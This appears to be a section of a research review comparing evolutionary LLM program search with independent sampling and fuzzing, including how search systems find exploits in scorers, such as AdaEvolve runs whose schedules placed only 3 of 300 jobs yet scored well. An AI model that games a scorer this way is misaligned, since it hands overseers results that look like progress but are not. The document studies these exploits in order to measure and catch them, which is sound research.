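Oved and colleagues measured how many tokens gpt-5-mini used for two kinds of proposal. An evolutionary proposal, for which the model sees earlier programs, used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens depending on the task and search system. A program written from the task description alone used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, an evolutionary proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens, ranging from 4.6 times on circle packing to 7.2 times on transaction scheduling. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, and both grow during a run. Retries and extra calls use more tokens, with one proposal taking 1.3 to 1.8 model calls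 on average.

If scoring takes little compute, feedback has to raise the exploit rate about sixfold before it reduces the tokens needed to find an exploit. The scheduling runs can't show whether it does. AdaEvolve spent about 260 million tokens on its 8,000 scheduling proposals, and two of its runs ended with schedules that placed only 3 of 300 jobs, so it found the exploit about once per 130 million tokens. The 8,000 independent samples contained no winning exploit, but they used only about 38 million tokens. If independent sampling found the exploit just as often per token, a pool of that size would miss it about 75% of the time.

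Oved and colleagues removed the exploits they had found, so their main comparison concerns legitimate progress. They divided the best score from evolutionary search by the best score from independent sampling. Over 15 combinations of task and search system, this ratio averaged 1.09 at equal numbers of proposals and 1.07 at equal numbers of tokens. Evolution won by 5% or less in 11 combinations and by 23 to 28% in three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Sampling came out very slightly ahead in the remaining one.

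Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal proposals changed the average only a little, because sampling had almost stopped improving and extra samples added little. The last doubling of the sample pool raised the best score by 0 to 3.6%, depending on the task. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might have widened its lead. The largest correction, from 5.06 to 1.02 for AdaEvolve on scheduling, came from removing the exploits. Evolution's lead also depended on the model. With gemini-2.5-flash, its average advantage at equal tokens was 30% on the three systems tasks.

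### Simple sampling at an equal price

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple baselines with the search system ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. One baseline was independent (best-of-N) sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generated a batch of programs, put a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompt, and repeated this for a few generations.

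Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of these results could be luck. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they are easier to run in parallel.

How people set up a problem sometimes mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, the baselines and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482.

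These experiments measure legitimate progress, not exploit finding, and none includes blind search. Sequential sampling would still be a useful control in a study of exploits. It shows the model earlier programs but doesn't choose them by score, so a partial exploit would get no extra descendants for scoring well. Comparing it with ordinary evolutionary search would help separate the effect of seeing earlier programs from the effect of selection.

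### Random and systematic testing

Software testers have compared informed and random generators for decades. Their work is relevant because a scorer is usually a program that takes candidates as inputs, and many of its flaws are bugs that only some inputs trigger.

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other failures. The simplest fuzzers generate inputs without information about the program's internals. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs, known as its coverage. It keeps inputs that reach new code and makes random changes to them.

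Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how long a more careful method can take per test and still be more efficient than random testing. They divide a program's possible inputs into k groups, so that the inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. Random testing picks inputs uniformly and takes 1 unit of time per test. An idealized systematic tester picks one input from each group, in random order and without repeats, and takes c units of time per test.

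With 100 groups of equal size and c = 2, the comparison goes as follows.

1. After 80 units of time, the systematic tester has run 40 tests and covered 40% of the input space.
2. Random testing has run 80 tests. Some of them repeat a group, but it has still covered 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%.
3. Random testing slows down as repeats become more common, while the systematic tester continues at the same pace.
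4. They draw level after 160 units, at about 80%.

For groups of any size, random testing is expected to cover a share x of the input space sooner if c exceeds roughly

1 / (e·x·(1 − x)),

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. The limit is about 4.1 for 90% of the input space and 37 for 99%, however large the program is. It is a generous limit. In simulations with a 99% target, the systematic tester could never afford to cost more than seven times as much.

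They derive another limit for finding as many errors as possible in n units of time. If the smallest group that reveals an error makes up a fraction q of the input space, random testing finds more errors on average whenever c is greater than

(n/k) / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ).

The same formula applies to other targets, such as distinct paths through a program. Böhme and Paul give an example with a million paths, the rarest of which has a probability of one in 100 million. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the budget is one hour, a systematic tool has to produce and run a test in less than about a second to be worth using.

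Their analysis excludes searches for a single failing input, the case closest to searching for a first exploit, but the same model covers it. If one of 1,000 equal groups contains a flaw and the tester has no idea which, systematic testing needs 500.5 tests on average, like any search that never repeats itself, and random testing needs 1,000. Avoiding repeats therefore just halves the average number of tests, so systematic testing is faster only if each of its tests takes less than about twice as long as a random one.

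**Systematic testing has a larger advantage when the flawed group is small.** If the group contains only one input in a million, random testing needs a million tests on average, while the systematic tester still needs 500.5 and can take about 2,000 times as long over each one. Böhme and Paul saw the same effect when they simulated a few huge groups and many tiny ones, with errors more likely in the tiny groups. Random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still match random testing. An engineered exploit resembles one of these tiny groups, because very few random edits produce a working counterfeit list, while a schedule that leaves out jobs resembles a larger group.

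Unlike the systematic tester, a language model has no information about where the groups begin and end, so it may write the same kind of program many times. It may also favor some groups over others, and could then need far fewer than 500 tries if those groups contain flaws, or far more if they don't.

Böhme and Paul also describe a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to the systematic method when random testing would take longer to make the next discovery. With groups of equal size and c = 5, it should switch after covering 80% of the groups. Someone checking a scorer for flaws could similarly try random edits first and call the model once those edits stop finding anything new.

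### Why each new flaw costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of bugs found grows with computing power, using more than four processor-years of data from nearly 300 programs and two greybox fuzzers. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. Finding more bugs in the same time is much harder, because each additional bug requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times, which ignores the time machines spend coordinating and so probably makes large searches look better than they are.

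This pattern follows if bugs have very different probabilities, because a bug that each input triggers with probability p takes an average of 1/p inputs to find. If a fuzzer triggers one bug once in every 100 inputs, another once in every 1,000 and a third once in every 10,000, each additional bug takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before.

A search that repeatedly finds an exploit, repairs the scorer and starts again would probably need more candidates to find each new flaw, because it tends to find the most common exploits first. If each flaw requires twice as many candidates as the last, a blind search that runs 1,000 times faster finds only about ten more flaws. A different proposer changes how likely each exploit is to turn up. An exploit that appears once in a million random edits may appear once in a thousand proposals from a language model, or never. Adding a different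 kind of proposer may therefore find more new flaws than running the first one for longer.

### A language model that writes the generator

*ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) uses a language model to write programs that generate test inputs. These programs then run without the model, which spreads the model's compute over many tests that each take little compute. The search starts from a generator that produces random text. In each of 50 rounds, a small model, CodeLlama-13B, writes 200 variants by continuing, filling in or combining existing generators. The search keeps the ten that together cover the most code. The finished generator supplies starting inputs to AFL++, a standard greybox fuzzer.

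Chen and colleagues tested this on seven programs, including the database SQLite and the Python interpreter CPython. The four alternatives were two generators that used grammars written by experts, one that added automatically learned rules to such a grammar, and GLADE, which learns a grammar from example inputs. Each method generated inputs for ten minutes, and AFL++ then ran on those inputs for 24 hours, with ten repetitions.

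ELFuzz's inputs covered the most code on every program, up to 434.8% more than the alternatives. On JSON and regular expressions, which have simple formats, the other methods nearly caught up within 24 hours. In three programs with artificially inserted bugs, ELFuzz triggered up to 216.7% more bugs than the other methods. It also found five new bugs in cvc5, a logic solver, in a trial that included no other method.

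These figures leave out the 20 to 55 hours that ELFuzz needed to write each generator. The next table shows how long each method took to trigger 75% as many inserted bugs as ELFuzz did in total. The last two columns add the time needed to write a generator or learn a grammar.

| Program | ELFuzz, fuzzing only | Best alternative, fuzzing only | ELFuzz, with preparation | Best alternative, with preparation |
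|---|---|---|---|---|
| libxml2 | 0.5 hours | 1.3 hours | 26.1 hours | 2.0 hours |
| CPython | 0.7 hours | 4.7 hours | 56.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| SQLite | 0.5 hours | 18.0 hours | 41.1 hours | 18.0 hours |

With preparation included, ELFuzz is slower on all three programs. This comparison is somewhat biased against ELFuzz because it excludes the time experts spent writing grammars. The generator can also be reused. On SQLite it saves 17.5 hours per campaign, so the total time saved would exceed the preparation time during the third such campaign.

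The advantage was larger for bugs that were harder to find. On libxml2, every method triggered the first quarter of the bugs in 10 or 11 minutes. But all five methods had some knowledge of the input format, so the experiment compares different kinds of informed search.

*SeedSmith* (2026) compares starting inputs written by language models with a fuzzer's default ones in directed fuzzing, which aims at a chosen place in the code. Across 59 bugs, the model-written inputs made AFL++ about three times faster on average, counting every failure as 24 hours. Most of that gain came from 16 bugs that the default inputs never triggered. On the 21 bugs that AFL++ triggered with both sets of inputs, it was only 1.46 times faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the view that knowledge matters most for flaws that random changes rarely reach.

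In a related test, the model-written inputs cost an average of $5.28 per target. At the 3.6 cents an hour assumed earlier, that would pay for about six more days of fuzzing on one processor. The default inputs didn't get this extra time, so the comparison doesn't show which method costs less per bug.

Costs also vary widely among tools that use language models. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) reports model costs of $2.00, $3.46 and $300 per bug for three of them. The $300 figure is based on a single real bug. Only 2% of that tool's reports were correct, so people would also have had to sort through many false alarms.

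### How far the testing analogy goes

A tester's job is to find flaws, while a model in a program search is instructed to solve a task and may find them only by chance. Results from fuzzing therefore show what an informed generator can do when it is used to break a program, but not how often a model asked for a good scheduler would produce an exploit.

Language models still tend to write ordinary programs when the goal is to find bugs. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) describes how models that write test programs for compilers can settle into repetitive styles. Its system runs several separate searches, each starting with instructions about a different topic. With GCC, a widely used compiler, it covered up to 27.1% more code on C programs than an earlier language-model fuzzer.

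Fuzzing and program search also differ in their feedback. Coverage rewards an input for reaching new code even if nothing goes wrong, which steers a fuzzer toward unfamiliar parts of the program. A score in program search gives no credit for novelty. When Chen and colleagues selected generators by how much code they covered, ignoring which code it was, coverage fell by 6.6 to 62.5%. Removing any one of the model's three ways of editing a generator reduced coverage by at most 26.2%. Even the amount of code covered alone is more informative for finding bugs than a scheduling score.

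A score can guide blind search better than code coverage does when partial exploits raise the score. For example, if a scheduler scores higher as it loses more jobs, selection can build on each small loss. In fuzzing guided by coverage, an input that nearly crashes a program is kept only if it also reaches new code. Fuzzing results may therefore understate how quickly blind search finds exploits that it can build in small steps that each raise the score.

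The time each trial takes also limits the comparison. Böhme and Falk chose programs from one large collection partly because those programs could run more than 1,000 inputs per second. Scoring a candidate program often takes seconds or minutes, and sometimes hours. Random generation loses much of its cost advantage when scoring is that slow, so a language model that isn't worth its cost in fuzzing could still be the cheaper way to find an exploit in a slow scorer.
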